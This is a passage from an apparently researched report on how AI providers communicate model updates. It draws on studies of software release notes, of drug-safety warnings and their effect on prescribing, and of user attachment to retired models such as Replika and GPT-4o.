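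Leaving out most changes can be sensible. The notes for Eclipse, a tool for programmers, often ran to about 16,000 words, while the median note for a minor Dropbox update had 28. Abebe and colleagues quote advice from an online forum that every additional sentence loses another 10% of the readers. This is a rule of thumb, not a measurement, but at that rate only 35% of readers would get through ten sentences (0.9¹⁰).

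The writers' choice of which changes to keep matters more. In the eight notes, new features and improvements were more likely to appear than bug fixes. Changes were also more likely to appear if they had taken longer, affected more files or drawn more comments from developers. These factors reflect how much work a change took, which is a poor guide to how many users it affects. For example, Anthropic's 100-word limit for Claude Code was a single line of text.

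*An Empirical Study of Release Note Production and Usage in Practice* (Bi, Xia and colleagues, 2020) classified 32,425 release notes from 1,000 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Of these notes, 79.3% mentioned fixed problems, 55.1% mentioned new features, and only 2.1% mentioned anything the user needed to do. These figures are compatible with the much lower ones from Abebe and colleagues, because a note can mention some fixes and omit most of them.

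Software release notes often include warnings. Abebe and colleagues found known problems or similar caveats in seven of the ten notes they examined closely, but some of OpenAI's notes from early 2026 listed only improvements.

*Demystifying Software Release Note Issues on GitHub* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2022) collected 1,731 GitHub posts about release notes and kept the 909 that described a relevant problem. There were 133 complaints about missing information and only three about unwanted information. The most common omission was a breaking change, which stops a user's existing programs from working. In one case, the release note for version 2.0 of Keras, a library for building AI models, gave a setting's new name but left out that its meaning had also changed.

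Another 115 complaints were about notes that were hard to find or that people wanted in more places, and 22 were about how projects notified users. These counts don't include changes that were left out of the notes and that nobody noticed.

Release notes in app stores can contain very little information. *An Empirical Study on Release Notes Patterns of Popular Apps*, by Yang, Hassan and colleagues, covers 2,232 popular free apps in the Google Play store over three years. Developers of 59% of the apps tended to reuse earlier notes. The clothing retailer Old Navy described five consecutive versions of its app as "GUI enhancements and minor fixes". A reviewer of another app complained that its notes left it "anyone's guess" whether an update had fixed a problem or would make things worse. Apps with longer notes tended to have higher ratings, but this may be because developers who write careful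 notes also make better apps.

### Where writers and readers disagree

Bi and colleagues also asked 314 people who write or use release notes to rate 27 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Writers and readers differed significantly on nine statements. The table shows four of these nine, followed by one on which the groups agreed.

| Statement | Writers | Readers |
|---|---|---|
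| Notes should describe fixed problems more clearly | 3.20 | 4.04 |
| Unclear descriptions of problems make notes less useful to testers | 3.01 | 3.89 |
| Notes should cover qualities such as speed and security | 4.04 | 3.38 |
| Notes should say what to expect in the next release | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Notes should include potential problems with the current version | 3.98 | 3.91 |

Readers wanted clearer descriptions of fixes, while writers were close to neutral. One participant called "Bug fixes and performance improvements" "completely meaningless". Even though both groups wanted notes to include potential problems, four readers told Bi and colleagues in interviews that most current notes contained little about risks.

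Nearly all of these readers were software professionals, and even they need different things from release notes. Nath (2022), in *Exploring Relevant Artifacts of Release Notes*, surveyed 32 professionals about the information that different roles need. Nath says people struggle to write and read release notes partly because it is hard to organise them around those needs. A chatbot's notes have to serve a wider audience, from programmers to people asking for a recipe.

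### What ordinary users do with update messages

Yang and colleagues cite a Reddit poll in which 311 of 372 people said they read the release notes of mobile apps. People who answer a poll about release notes probably care about them more than most, so the share of all app users who read them is likely much lower.

Vaniea and Rashidi (2016), in *Tales of Software Updates*, asked 307 people in the United States to describe updates they remembered. Of those who had installed the first update they described, 32% said they had tried to read about it online beforehand, compared with 46.6% of those who had not installed it. Overall, roughly a third had looked for information, often from friends, forums and reviews. One person skipped an Instagram update after hearing "bad things" about it. People probably do less research on updates they don't remember.

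Most of these people also had a decision to make that reading could help with. A chatbot user usually can't refuse an update, so she has less reason to read about it. She is more like the nine people in the survey who learned of an update only after it had happened. Six got a notification, and three noticed that the software had changed.

Many people also have trouble seeing what an update is for. *Quantifying Users' Beliefs about Software Updates* (2018) reports a survey of 200 people about 15 common complaints. In the survey, 29.2% often saw updates as unnecessary, and 40.5% often objected to inconveniences such as restarts and long installations. The paper attributes the problem partly to generic messages that lack concrete information, and recommends explaining the purpose of each update.

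The same paper summarises two earlier studies. Fagan and colleagues (2015) surveyed 155 users and found that some design features made update messages annoying and confusing. Mathur and colleagues (2016) interviewed 30 users and described updating as an "information problem", because people looked for details such as an update's source and installation time. Haney and colleagues, cited by Mohanty and colleagues, found that unclear notifications often confused owners of smart-home devices, and suggested giving them clearer messages and more control over when updates happen.

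A bad update can affect how people treat later ones. In Vaniea and Rashidi's survey, 88 stories described delaying or skipping an update, and 25 described giving up on updates. Vaniea and Rashidi also cite an earlier study in which 8 of 24 iTunes users stopped updating after an unexpected change to the program's appearance, even though later updates didn't change its appearance. People with experiences like these may take "updated" to mean "worse", although some participants in Pareek and colleagues' experiment took it to mean "better".

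Some people respond by trying to take control of updates. One respondent turned off automatic updates after Windows restarted to install one during a paid online task, and the task expired before the computer was ready again. Others wanted less involvement, and one was dissatisfied with any program that didn't update itself. A release note gives little comfort to users who want control if they can't postpone the change it describes.

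### How little of this measures understanding

Abebe, Bi, Yang and their colleagues analysed the text of release notes, and Wu and colleagues analysed complaints. Survey respondents reported what they preferred or remembered. None of these studies tested whether people could read a release note and then predict what the software would do.

Wash, Rader and colleagues, in *Out of the Loop*, came closer to testing understanding. They compared what 37 Windows 7 users thought was happening on their computers with logs of what actually happened. According to the summary in *Quantifying Users' Beliefs about Software Updates*, automatic updates that tried to involve users in decisions left them with a poor understanding of updating and less secure computers. But the study tested how well people understood the updating process, not how well they understood a particular release note.

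Installation records avoid some of the problems with surveys, but they can't show whether people understood an update message, because a person can install an update without understanding the message. *Asking for a Friend* (2018) compares 517,932 measurements of real updates with 2,092 survey responses to the same update messages. It gives good reasons for the comparison: people misremember what they did, mispredict what they will do and adjust their answers to suit whoever is asking.

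A direct test for an AI release note would be fairly simple. A provider could show people 20 requests, ten of which the new version handles differently, and ask them to pick out those ten. Half of the participants would read the note first. If H is the share of changed requests that a person picks and F is the share of unchanged requests that she picks by mistake, her score is:

H − F

Someone who guesses will score about zero. A reader who is so alarmed by the note that she picks all 20 requests will also score zero, because H (the share of changed requests she picked) and F (the share of unchanged requests she picked) will both be 1. A reader who picks eight of the ten changed requests and two of the ten others scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The note has taught people something if those who read it score higher than those who didn't.

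### Why an AI release note is harder to write

One of the app release notes that Yang and colleagues examined includes the line "Fixed a crash on empty comments." The line describes one situation and one result, so readers know they can now submit an empty comment without crashing the app. The developer can be confident about this after changing the relevant code and testing it.

A new AI model rarely changes in such a simple way. For a request x, let p_old(x) be the chance that the old version answers well, and p_new(x) the chance that the new one does. The change is

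Δ(x) = p_new(x) − p_old(x)

for every request that anyone might type. A line such as "better at maths" usually describes only the average of Δ over the provider's test questions. It would have been true of GPT-5.5, but it would have misled anyone who relied on the model for the kinds of olympiad question on which it got worse.

The provider may not know about many of the changes in an updated model's behavior. The developers of Solr, one of the programs in Abebe and colleagues' study, had a list of 113 changes for one version and chose seven for the release note. Retraining a model produces no such list, so the provider has to discover the changes through testing.

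Testing can easily miss rare faults. If a new fault appears in one conversation in 1,000, the chance of missing it in n random test conversations is 0.999ⁿ, so the provider would need about 3,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. If each had held one conversation in a week, the fault would have appeared about 500,000 times.

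Those 3,000 tests would also have to resemble what people ask. Mohanty and colleagues point out that people use models for work developers never anticipated, which makes thorough testing impractical and costly. They say this leads to silent updates or very brief descriptions. A vague AI release note may therefore mean the provider doesn't know what else to write, whereas the developers of a shopping app can look up what they changed.

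Some AI updates are much easier to describe. If a provider changes a setting, a usage limit or the rule that decides which model answers, it can state what it changed, though it may not know how the change will affect the quality of the answers.

### What users could predict from three AI notes

One way to judge a line in a release note is to ask what behaviour would show a user that it was wrong. If almost any behaviour would fit the line, it doesn't help users predict what the model will do. OpenAI's promise of a "more proactive" GPT-4o in April 2025 was nearly that vague. The table applies the same test to three later OpenAI notes about ChatGPT.

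| What OpenAI told users | What a user could predict | What remained unclear |
|---|---|---|
| **October 2025:** conversations showing signs of acute distress go to GPT-5 Instant, even if the user picked another non-reasoning model | A different model may answer during a crisis | What counts as a sign of acute distress |
| **October 2025:** ChatGPT names the active model if asked | She can check whether the model has changed | Whether the change makes the answer better |
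| **March 2026:** GPT-5.3 Instant uses fewer teasers like "You'll never believe…" | A recipe will more often end without a hook | How much more often, and whether the recipes are any better |
| **October 2026:** GPT-6 is more concise | Answers will usually be shorter | Whether they leave out exceptions or warnings |
| **October 2026:** GPT-6 is less flattering | She will get less praise | Whether the model will object more often to a bad plan |
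| **October 2026:** the change covers the Free and Go plans, but not the main GPT-6 model on Plus and Pro | She can tell whether her plan is affected | How different GPT-6 now is on the two groups of plans |

The lines about plans and routing help users most in predicting the model's behavior, because they describe rules that OpenAI set. A Plus subscriber could conclude from them that a sudden change in the main GPT-6 model had some other cause. The lines about manner give the direction of a change but not its size, so a user who still gets an occasional teaser can't tell whether the update has reached her.

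None of the six lines mentions a subject on which ChatGPT had become more or less accurate. The owner of the small firm could read all three notes carefully and still not know whether to check more answers about employment law. A change described as "more concise" could even have lowered quality, as happened after Claude Code's 100-word limit.

A figure can make a line in a release note more useful. For example, Anthropic reported 85% fewer model switches with Fable 5's retrained biology filter. A nurse whose 100 questions had all triggered a switch could now expect about 15 switches. But that estimate assumes her questions resemble Anthropic's tests, so the company would also need to describe the kinds of questions it used.

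A release note about contract summaries might include this invented line: "In our tests, summaries of contracts longer than 50 pages missed an important term 12% of the time, up from 5%." A lawyer who read it would know which task had got worse and by how much, and would have a reason to check long contracts more carefully. The provider would have to test both versions of the model on long contracts to write it.

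### Notes drafted by language models

Language models can already do much of the work of writing release notes for ordinary software. *SmartNote* (Daneshyan, He and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that an experienced developer can take up to eight hours to write one release note. The paper's tool uses GPT-4o to summarise changes to a program, sort them and remove the less important ones. The researchers compared its notes for 23 projects with the projects' original notes and the output of two older tools.

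More than 80% of the human evaluators agreed that SmartNote did best on completeness, clarity and organisation. Its notes covered 81% of the recorded code changes. Abebe and colleagues counted changes differently, so this figure isn't directly comparable with their 6–26%. The fuller coverage made the notes less concise, and SmartNote ranked second for conciseness in the human ratings and third in the automated ones.

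Meng, Ren and Visser (2025), in *ReleaseEval*, tested language models on 94,987 release notes from 3,369 software projects. The models consistently outperformed older methods, whether they worked from programmers' descriptions of their changes or from the changed code. But they still struggled with the code, where they had to work out what had changed without a summary of each change.

That problem is harder for AI updates. Retraining can change billions of weights, and no programmer has described how each change affects the model's answers. A language model could instead compare the old and new versions' answers to the same requests and describe the differences. But the resulting note would cover only the requests someone thought to include, and it might make a confident claim about a whole subject based on a few chance differences. High ratings for clarity wouldn't reveal that mistake,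 because a false claim can be clearly written.

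## What happens to behaviour when an official label changes

Studies of release notes rarely record what readers did next, but studies of drug warnings often do, because insurers, pharmacies and health services keep records of prescriptions. A regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may learn of a danger only after doctors have prescribed a drug for years. It can then change the drug's official label, publish an alert or have the manufacturer write to doctors, and researchers can check whether prescribing changed.

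Like a chatbot user after an update, a doctor who gets a drug warning has to work out which cases no longer suit a habit that used to seem right. But the drug hasn't changed, only what is known about it, so her past experience is still evidence about it, unlike a chatbot user's experience of an older version. Drug warnings also nearly always call for less use or more care, so they are a better guide to how people respond to news of a decline than to news of an improvement.

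### The interrupted time series

Regulators can rarely send a warning to randomly chosen doctors and compare them with the rest. In *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*, Christine Lu of Harvard Medical School writes that studies which follow routine records over time may then provide the strongest evidence. The usual method is the interrupted time series. Researchers fit a line to the months before a warning, extend it, and compare it with what happened afterwards:

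Y_t = β₀ + β₁t + β₂D_t + β₃(t − T)D_t

Y_t is the number of prescriptions in month t, and T is the month of the warning. D_t is 0 before the warning and 1 from then on. The trend before the warning is β₁, the immediate jump is β₂, and the change in the trend is β₃. The relative effect after a year is

(β₂ + 12β₃) ÷ (β₀ + β₁(T + 12))

*Prescribing Variation in General Practices in England*, a study of a warning about the bladder drug mirabegron, notes that simple before-and-after comparisons may overestimate a warning's effect because they ignore existing trends, and that stronger designs tend to find smaller or mixed effects. Suppose prescriptions for a drug fall by 10 a month in the year before a warning, from 1,000 to 880. If that trend continued, they would reach 760 a year later. If the warning causes an immediate drop of 40 and then speeds up the decline by 3 a month, they will reach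 684 instead, which is 10% below the trend. Comparing 880 with 684 would give a fall of 22%, but more than half of that would have happened without the warning.

The method assumes that nothing else disturbed the trend at the same time. But newspapers may report the danger in the same week, an insurer may stop paying for the drug, or a rival may come onto the market. A comparison country can account for some of these effects. In *Influence of drug safety advisories on drug utilisation*, Morrow, Mintzes and colleagues (2022) subtracted the change in drug use in a country that had issued no such warning, where they could find one. That removes the effect of a study that doctors in both countries read, but not that of a television report in only one of them.

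### Cisapride and troglitazone

Cisapride, a drug for night-time heartburn, could cause fatal heart rhythms in people who took certain other medicines or had certain diseases. In June 1998 the FDA expanded the boxed warning on the label to rule out the drug's use in these patients, and the manufacturer wrote to health professionals.

Smalley, Shatin and colleagues (2000), in *Contraindicated use of cisapride*, compared the year before this action with the year after, using records from two private health plans and one state Medicaid programme, the public insurance for people on low incomes. In the year before, the new label would have ruled out cisapride for 26%, 30% and 60% of its users at the three sites. In the year after, it ruled out the drug for 24%, 28% and 58%. Contraindicated use also fell only slightly among patients who started cisapride after the warning, whose doctors had no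 existing treatment to stop.

The number of cisapride users in the study fell by about 10%, from 24,840 to 22,459. Enrolment in the plans may explain part of the drop, but some doctors may also have become warier of the drug in general. Doctors did not become much better at avoiding prescribing it to the patients it endangered.

*Drug Utilization of Cisapride and Contraindicated Drugs* (2000) reports a more encouraging result from another group of insured patients. Overlapping prescriptions for cisapride and a forbidden medicine fell by 15% after a warning in October 1995 and by a further 30% after another in June 1998. The two studies may disagree less than they seem, because the second counted only conflicts with other medicines, not with diseases, and gave relative changes. If 7 in every 100 cisapride users had been taking a forbidden medicine, a 30% fall would have meant about 2 fewer,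 the size of change that Smalley and colleagues called immaterial.

Troglitazone, a diabetes drug, went on sale in the United States in March 1997, and multiple warnings recommended that doctors regularly test patients' blood for liver damage. The drug left the market 36 months later, after reports of 90 cases of liver failure. Those cases don't show how many doctors ordered the tests. But *Impact of FDA Risk Communications on Health Care Utilization and Health Behaviors* (Dusetzina, 2011) found no evidence that advice to monitor patients had large or lasting effects for any of the drugs studied, and found that repeating the advice added little.

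### What the reviews found

Dusetzina's review covers 49 American studies of 16 kinds of drug. Warnings against prescribing two drugs together mostly worked, but often only after more than a year or several repetitions. Responses to general calls for caution varied widely.

*Impact of medicines regulatory risk communications in the UK on prescribing* (Weatherburn, Guthrie and colleagues, 2020) re-analysed published data on British warnings, using the same time-series method throughout. The table gives the average change in prescribing after 12 months, compared with the earlier trend.

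| Type of action or message | Change in prescribing of the drug |
|---|---|
| The drug leaves the market | −78% |
| The regulator restricts or changes its approved uses | −34% |
| "Be aware" of a risk, with no specific advice | −11% |
| Any action, announced by letter to health professionals | −47% |
| Any action, announced in a drug bulletin | −13% |

When Weatherburn and colleagues compared restrictions alone, the fall was still larger after letters (42%) than after bulletins (17%). This suggests that the difference isn't due only to regulators using letters for more drastic actions, though the margins of error around the two figures overlap.

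Morrow and colleagues found much smaller effects. They screened 128 warnings from several countries and picked 24 by fixed criteria. For the 20 that did not concern dosage, prescribing fell by 5.8% on average over the following 11 months (margin of error 0.7% to 10.9%). Only eight of those 20 warnings were followed by a fall of more than 5%.

The choice of warnings explains much of the gap. Of the 40 studies in Weatherburn and colleagues' review, 26 covered just four types of drug, and researchers may be more likely to study and publish on warnings that drew a lot of attention. Researchers had also often reported the danger in academic papers before the regulator acted, so Weatherburn and colleagues judged most of the studies to be at high risk of bias. Morrow and colleagues' figure is the better estimate for a typical warning. But it may be too low for a sustained campaign, because they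 excluded warnings issued within six months of another intervention, and their sample had hardly any major restrictions.

In one of the four dosage warnings, the FDA advised lower doses of the sleeping pill zolpidem. Doctors then prescribed weaker pills but more of them, and the total amount dispensed rose by about 18% relative to the control. A researcher who checked only whether doctors followed the advice would have concluded that the warning worked.

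In Europe, de Vries, Denig and colleagues reviewed 60 publications on 31 letters to health professionals (*Mixed Impact of Direct Healthcare Professional Communications When Considering Proximal Outcomes*, 2025). For 30 of the 82 outcomes with a clear result, at least three-quarters of the analyses found the intended effect. The seriousness of the risks made no detectable difference to the letters' impact, even when the risks included death.

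De Vries and colleagues also describe a case in which doctors understood a warning but didn't fully act on it. Valproate, an epilepsy drug, can seriously harm a child if the mother takes it during pregnancy. A survey found that doctors knew the risks and the required precautions well, particularly if they remembered getting the warning letter. But the same researchers also looked at prescriptions and found that the measures had only a limited effect.

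### When a warning spreads too far

A warning can also change behaviour where it doesn't apply, which researchers call spillover. Suppose a doctor has 100 patients on a drug that endangers 10 of them. After a warning, she stops it for 2 of those 10 and for 18 of the other 90. The drug still endangers 10% of the patients who take it (8 of 80), and 18 people have lost a treatment that suited them, even though the 20% fall in prescribing looks like a success.

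De Vries and colleagues mention a hormonal drug, a combination of cyproterone and ethinylestradiol, for which prescribing fell overall but the proportion of prescriptions going to the patients at risk did not improve. Warnings can also affect products they do not target. Weatherburn and colleagues report that prescriptions of fluoxetine fell after British warnings about giving children certain other antidepressants.

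Unintended effects are easy to miss because few researchers look for them. *Unintended impact of pharmacovigilance regulatory interventions* counted 96 European publications on the impact of regulatory action, and only 23 of them examined unintended effects. An American example is varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking. *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use Associated With US Food and Drug Administration* safety warnings, a study of prescribing, found that varenicline use fell by 38% in Medicaid. The researchers warn that this may have harmed public health, since smoking is dangerous too.

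### The antidepressant warning

The most disputed case is the FDA's warning about antidepressants for young people. Before issuing it, the FDA had specialists re-examine 23 trials in children and adolescents without knowing who had taken the drug. The odds of suicidal thoughts or behaviour were 1.71 times as high on antidepressants as on a placebo, according to *Duty to Warn* (Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry, 2020). Nobody in the trials died by suicide. The FDA published an advisory in 2003 and announced a boxed warning, its strongest kind, in October 2004. It later extended the warning to young adults.

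The FDA wanted its warnings to make doctors watch young patients more closely for suicidal thoughts. *Intended and Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings* (Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues, 2024), the most recent systematic review, found 34 studies of the warnings' aftermath, 11 of which met its standards for research design. HMP Global Learning Network reports that only one study had examined whether doctors monitored patients more closely. So after twenty years, there is very little evidence about whether the warnings did what the FDA intended.

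There is more evidence that young people got less treatment. Antidepressant use fell by 20–50% and visits to doctors for depression by 20–40%, according to The Hospitalist's account of the review. The fall in visits is a form of spillover, because a warning about a risk of the drugs is no reason to stop seeing a doctor about depression.

Soumerai and colleagues also found an abrupt rise in suicides and in poisonings with psychiatric drugs, and concluded that the warnings may now do more harm than good. An influential 2007 study by Gibbons and colleagues had made an earlier version of this claim, blaming the warning for a rise in youth suicides between 2003 and 2004. Spielmans and colleagues criticised that study, pointing out that the boxed warning came only in October 2004 and that the suicide rate hardly changed in 2005. The earlier advisory could have had some effect before October, but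 the 2007 study has too few yearly figures to distinguish such an effect from chance.

A 2014 study by Lu and colleagues used a longer data series but had no direct record of suicide attempts, so it counted poisonings with psychiatric drugs instead. Critics quoted by the BMJ objected that the hospital codes for deliberate self-harm were unusable in this data. Two researchers whose work Lu and colleagues had cited to support the poisoning measure wrote that it was not a good one. Lu and colleagues defended their study.

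Spielmans and colleagues add that antidepressant use in that study changed by less than one percentage point, which can be consistent with a fall of 20–50%. If the share of teenagers taking antidepressants fell from 2% before a warning to 1.4% afterwards, use would have fallen by 30%, but by only 0.6 percentage points. In a city with 100,000 teenagers, 600 fewer would be taking the drugs. Any harm from losing the drugs themselves would be limited to that small group, although the fall in visits could have affected many more.

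Mad in America, a website critical of psychiatric drugs, objects that the 2024 review rests on correlations, and it cites newer work on suicide attempts among young people taking antidepressants. The fall in treatment is well supported, but the warning has not been proven to have increased suicidal behaviour, because no study could randomise who received it and the best-known measure of attempts is weak. The fall in treatment is itself a serious problem for anyone writing a notice. The FDA asked for more vigilance, but many people seem to have avoided treatment instead. An AI user who reads "check answers about employment law more carefully" may likewise stop asking about employment law.

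### Leaflets that people read for themselves

An ordinary chatbot user is more like a patient reading the leaflet in a box of pills than like a doctor, who is trained to act on warnings. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 27 studies of how regulators' rules for such leaflets and labels affect readers.

Finding information was often harder than understanding it. In tests of three leaflets that met European rules, people found 75% of the topics they were looking for and understood about 90% of what they found. American medication guides, which pharmacies hand out with certain drugs, averaged 1,923 words. The 449 patients tested on them averaged 53%, and those with low literacy scored about 24 points lower. In a separate survey of people who had received such guides, 87% rated them average to very easy to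 understand. A provider that asks users whether its notice was clear could also get answers that overstate how well they understood it.

Patients taking statins, which lower cholesterol, greatly overestimated the risk of side effects when it was described in words instead of numbers. They estimated that a "common" side effect would affect 34% of users, compared with 8% when they saw the equivalent number. For a "rare" side effect, they estimated 18% instead of 2%. If chatbot users read such words the same way, a notice that a model "rarely" misreads tables could make them far too cautious, and a figure would be more useful.

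In a randomised study of 1,397 adults, people who read one-page versions also understood more than people who read a four-page guide, but they made no better decisions when they had to apply the information. None of the studies in the review directly showed that better leaflets led to fewer medication errors or injuries.

### What effective warnings had, and whether AI users could have it

Prescribing fell most when regulators removed the choice. AI providers can also remove the choice of model for a single task, which works even if no user reads a notice. Anthropic did this when Fable 5's filter sent biology questions to another model. A provider that finds its new model worse at employment law could send those questions to the old one.

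A milder version of the same approach is to add obstacles. In the Spanish region of Valencia, doctors were prescribing fast-acting fentanyl, a strong opioid, for pain not caused by cancer, which its label did not cover. *Impact of Three Safety Interventions Targeting Off-Label Use of Immediate-Release Fentanyl* found that these prescriptions fell steadily while a review of patients' medication added obstacles to prescribing, but gradually rose again soon after the review ended. A national safety warning had no apparent benefit. A chatbot could require confirmation before it drafts a dismissal letter, although users would probably tire of this.

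Specific instructions seem to help. In Britain, use of a drug fell much more after restrictions than after "be aware" messages. Morrow and colleagues found falls of 11% after warnings that gave explicit prescribing advice and 4% after the others. The first group had only five warnings, however, so the difference could be chance. *Differential Impact of Two Risk Communications on Antipsychotic Prescribing* used prescribing data from Scotland to compare two UK warnings about giving antipsychotic drugs to people with dementia. The evidence of an effect was much stronger for the 2004 warning than for the 2009 one. The researchers link this to differences in design and distribution. AI providers can write specific instructions just as easily if their tests have shown which task got worse.

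The kind of instruction also matters. Stopping a drug takes one decision per patient, while monitoring means remembering a test for months, and advice to monitor has the worst record in Dusetzina's review. The most natural advice after an AI update is to check answers more often, which is a form of monitoring. "Use the other model for contracts" requires one decision and might work better. People also make mistakes with short sequences of actions. When 710 consumers tried out a label for naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, at least 90% got each main step right, but only 81% managed the full sequence of checking the person, giving the drug and calling for help.

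That advice also depends on having another model to use. Dusetzina found that doctors abandoned a drug faster when alternatives existed, and Weatherburn and colleagues found that prescriptions of substitutes rose by 28% on average after a warning. Doctors can look up how well a substitute drug works. A chatbot user can open a rival product in seconds, but the owner of a small firm, for example, has no easy way to find out whether it is better at employment law.

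A release notes page is like a drug bulletin, since people see it only if they look for it. An email or a message inside the product is more like a letter to doctors. But most users have no equivalent of the doctor, who reads the letter on behalf of hundreds of patients and has a professional duty to act on it. In a large organisation, the IT department may play this role by testing an update and changing a setting for everyone. Software companies that build on a model can do the same for their customers. A lawyer who pays for her own subscription has to read the notice and decide how to respond herself.

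Reminders at the moment of decision partly make up for a reader's forgetfulness. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* found that alerts in doctors' software improved prescribing in 8 of 13 randomised trials. Weaker studies showed a clear benefit more often, in 50 of 56, but the trials are more reliable.

Existing habits are a further obstacle. Dusetzina found that warnings changed treatment more often for people new to a drug than for those already taking it, although the cisapride warnings made little difference even for new users. After an AI update, only existing users have outdated habits to unlearn.

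Unlike drug regulators, AI providers can randomise who sees a notice. A provider could show a notice about employment law to a random half of its users and compare how often each half copies an answer without asking a follow-up question. Copying is only a rough sign of reliance, because users may not act on what they copy. The provider should also make the comparison for subjects the notice doesn't mention. If copying fell by 30% for employment law and by 25% for everything else, most of the effect would be spillover.

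## When users are attached to the old behaviour

The owner of a small firm can act on a notice that a model has become worse at employment law. But someone who talked to GPT-4o every evening because it was warm can do little with a notice that its replacement is more reserved, and she probably noticed from the first reply. Her problem is the loss of a way of talking she valued, not a mistaken belief about how often the model is right, so more accurate information won't solve it.

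For her, recalibration can still include relearning how to talk to the new model. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, analysed about 140,000 chats by 7,955 people and found that users settled on a few ways of phrasing requests within a handful of sessions. When people moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, they began experimenting again. She may also have believed that GPT-4o would be there for as long as she wanted it, a false belief that the provider could have corrected before she became attached.

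If a user took the old model's encouragement as evidence that her plans were good, she has the usual calibration problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that the old model praised 95% of good plans and 90% of bad ones, while the new one praises 80% of good plans and 40% of bad ones. For a plan with an even chance of being good, praise from the old model raises that chance only to 51% (0.95 ÷ 1.85), while praise from the new one raises it to 67% (0.80 ÷ 1.20). She could therefore like the new model less and still have better reason to believe its praise.

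### Replika in February 2023

Replika is an app that gives each user an AI companion, which can act as a friend, partner or spouse. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's owner, Luka, to stop processing Italians' data because minors could access sexual content. Luka then removed erotic role-play for users everywhere without telling them. Companions that used to flirt back now answered "let's change the subject".

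*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) uses 12,793 posts made on Reddit's Replika forums in January and February. Negative posts per day rose from 23 before the change to 141 after it, and positive posts per day rose from 24 to 60. The share of posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 0.13% to 0.65%, and the share that mentioned refunds rose from 0.10% to 3.30%. The share of negative posts did not rise in the same weeks of 2022, or after another Replika update in June 2023.

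Two of the researchers read 100 of the posts that a program had labelled sad. Only 65 explicitly expressed sadness, and 40 tied it to the loss of the person's Replika. Many users did grieve, but the automatic counts overstate how common this was.

People who post in these forums are unusually committed. In a survey of 101 of them, respondents felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, though not as close as to a close relative. Another 120 users imagined losing various things for good and rated how much they would mourn each on a scale from 0 to 100. The ratings were 64 for their Replika, 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand.

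De Freitas has since compared Replika's change with the arrival of GPT-5 in ChatGPT, using 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each. Boles (2026) reports in the Harvard Gazette article *Chatbot attachment issues* that negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Of the posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 20% for Replika and 15% for ChatGPT also mentioned mental health. These mentions are not diagnoses, and De Freitas expects such users to react more strongly than the average person.

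An update can cause grief even if it doesn't make a companion worse. De Freitas and colleagues asked 302 users of companion apps to imagine an update and rate how much they would mourn the original companion. The average was 14 out of 100 if the companion stayed the same, 21 if it only became better at language, and 40 if it could also talk to, and be in love with, many more users at once. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) proposes that people feel a loss when the changes no longer fit their picture of who the companion is. A provider's accuracy tests would not detect this mismatch.

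### GPT-4o's withdrawal, return and retirement

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to GPT-4o. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users. The Guardian quoted Sam Altman as saying it was a mistake to suddenly withdraw models that people depended on for their work.

The restored GPT-4o service differed somewhat from the old one because by late September OpenAI's router could send emotional conversations to a different model. OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT on 29 January 2026 and retired it on 13 February. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), GPT-4o had been available for 641 days, 451 of them as the default.

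The protesters included people who had lost a tool and people who had lost a companion. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts by 381 accounts from the first nine days. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work or other tasks, 27% described an emotional bond, and 6% described both. One person had used the model as a partner in a creative business. Another said that without GPT-4o, the companion they called Rui no longer existed.

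Lai also found that 27.7% of posts that mentioned losing the choice of model made demands about users' rights, compared with 14.9% of other posts. There was no clear difference between the two groups in language about grief or friendship. This suggests that removing the choice caused a separate grievance. However, posts can't show what made people angry, and a few active accounts wrote many of them.

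Wu's study covers a longer period, with 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. A language model sorted them, and Wu's checks of its reliability are still incomplete. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or the relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. Of the posts that made a demand, 46% called for OpenAI to explain itself, respond or take responsibility, and 42% called for access to GPT-4o. Only 1% called for compensation or similar redress.

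### Releases that users welcomed

People who post under #keep4o have already taken a side. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) uses a wider sample of 668,063 Reddit posts about several providers' models, posted from October 2022 to December 2025. It compares posts from equal periods before and after each release. The table shows how the shares of positive and negative posts changed, in percentage points.

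| Release | Positive posts | Negative posts | What people discussed more afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | +5.3 | −10.5 | Programming, as Claude Code opened to the public |
| Grok 3 | +4.2 | +8.0 | Unmet expectations, politics and Grok's personality |
| GPT-5 | −3.5 | +10.3 | Lost features, forced upgrades and worse performance |
| DeepSeek R1 | −8.1 | +16.0 | Errors and downtime, but also its technical quality |

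Users also received Claude 3, 3.5 and 4.5 well, but not Claude 4.1. DeepSeek R1 got the worst reaction because many new users couldn't get through to it, which had little to do with attachment. Reactions to OpenAI's models improved again with GPT-5.1, mainly because people complained less about what they had lost with GPT-5. Paying users had GPT-4o back by then, which may have helped.

A provider shouldn't assume that every update will cause grief. The users at risk are those who had a relationship with the old version and can no longer use it. A message of sympathy would confuse a programmer who was pleased with Claude 4.

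### Which remedies have evidence

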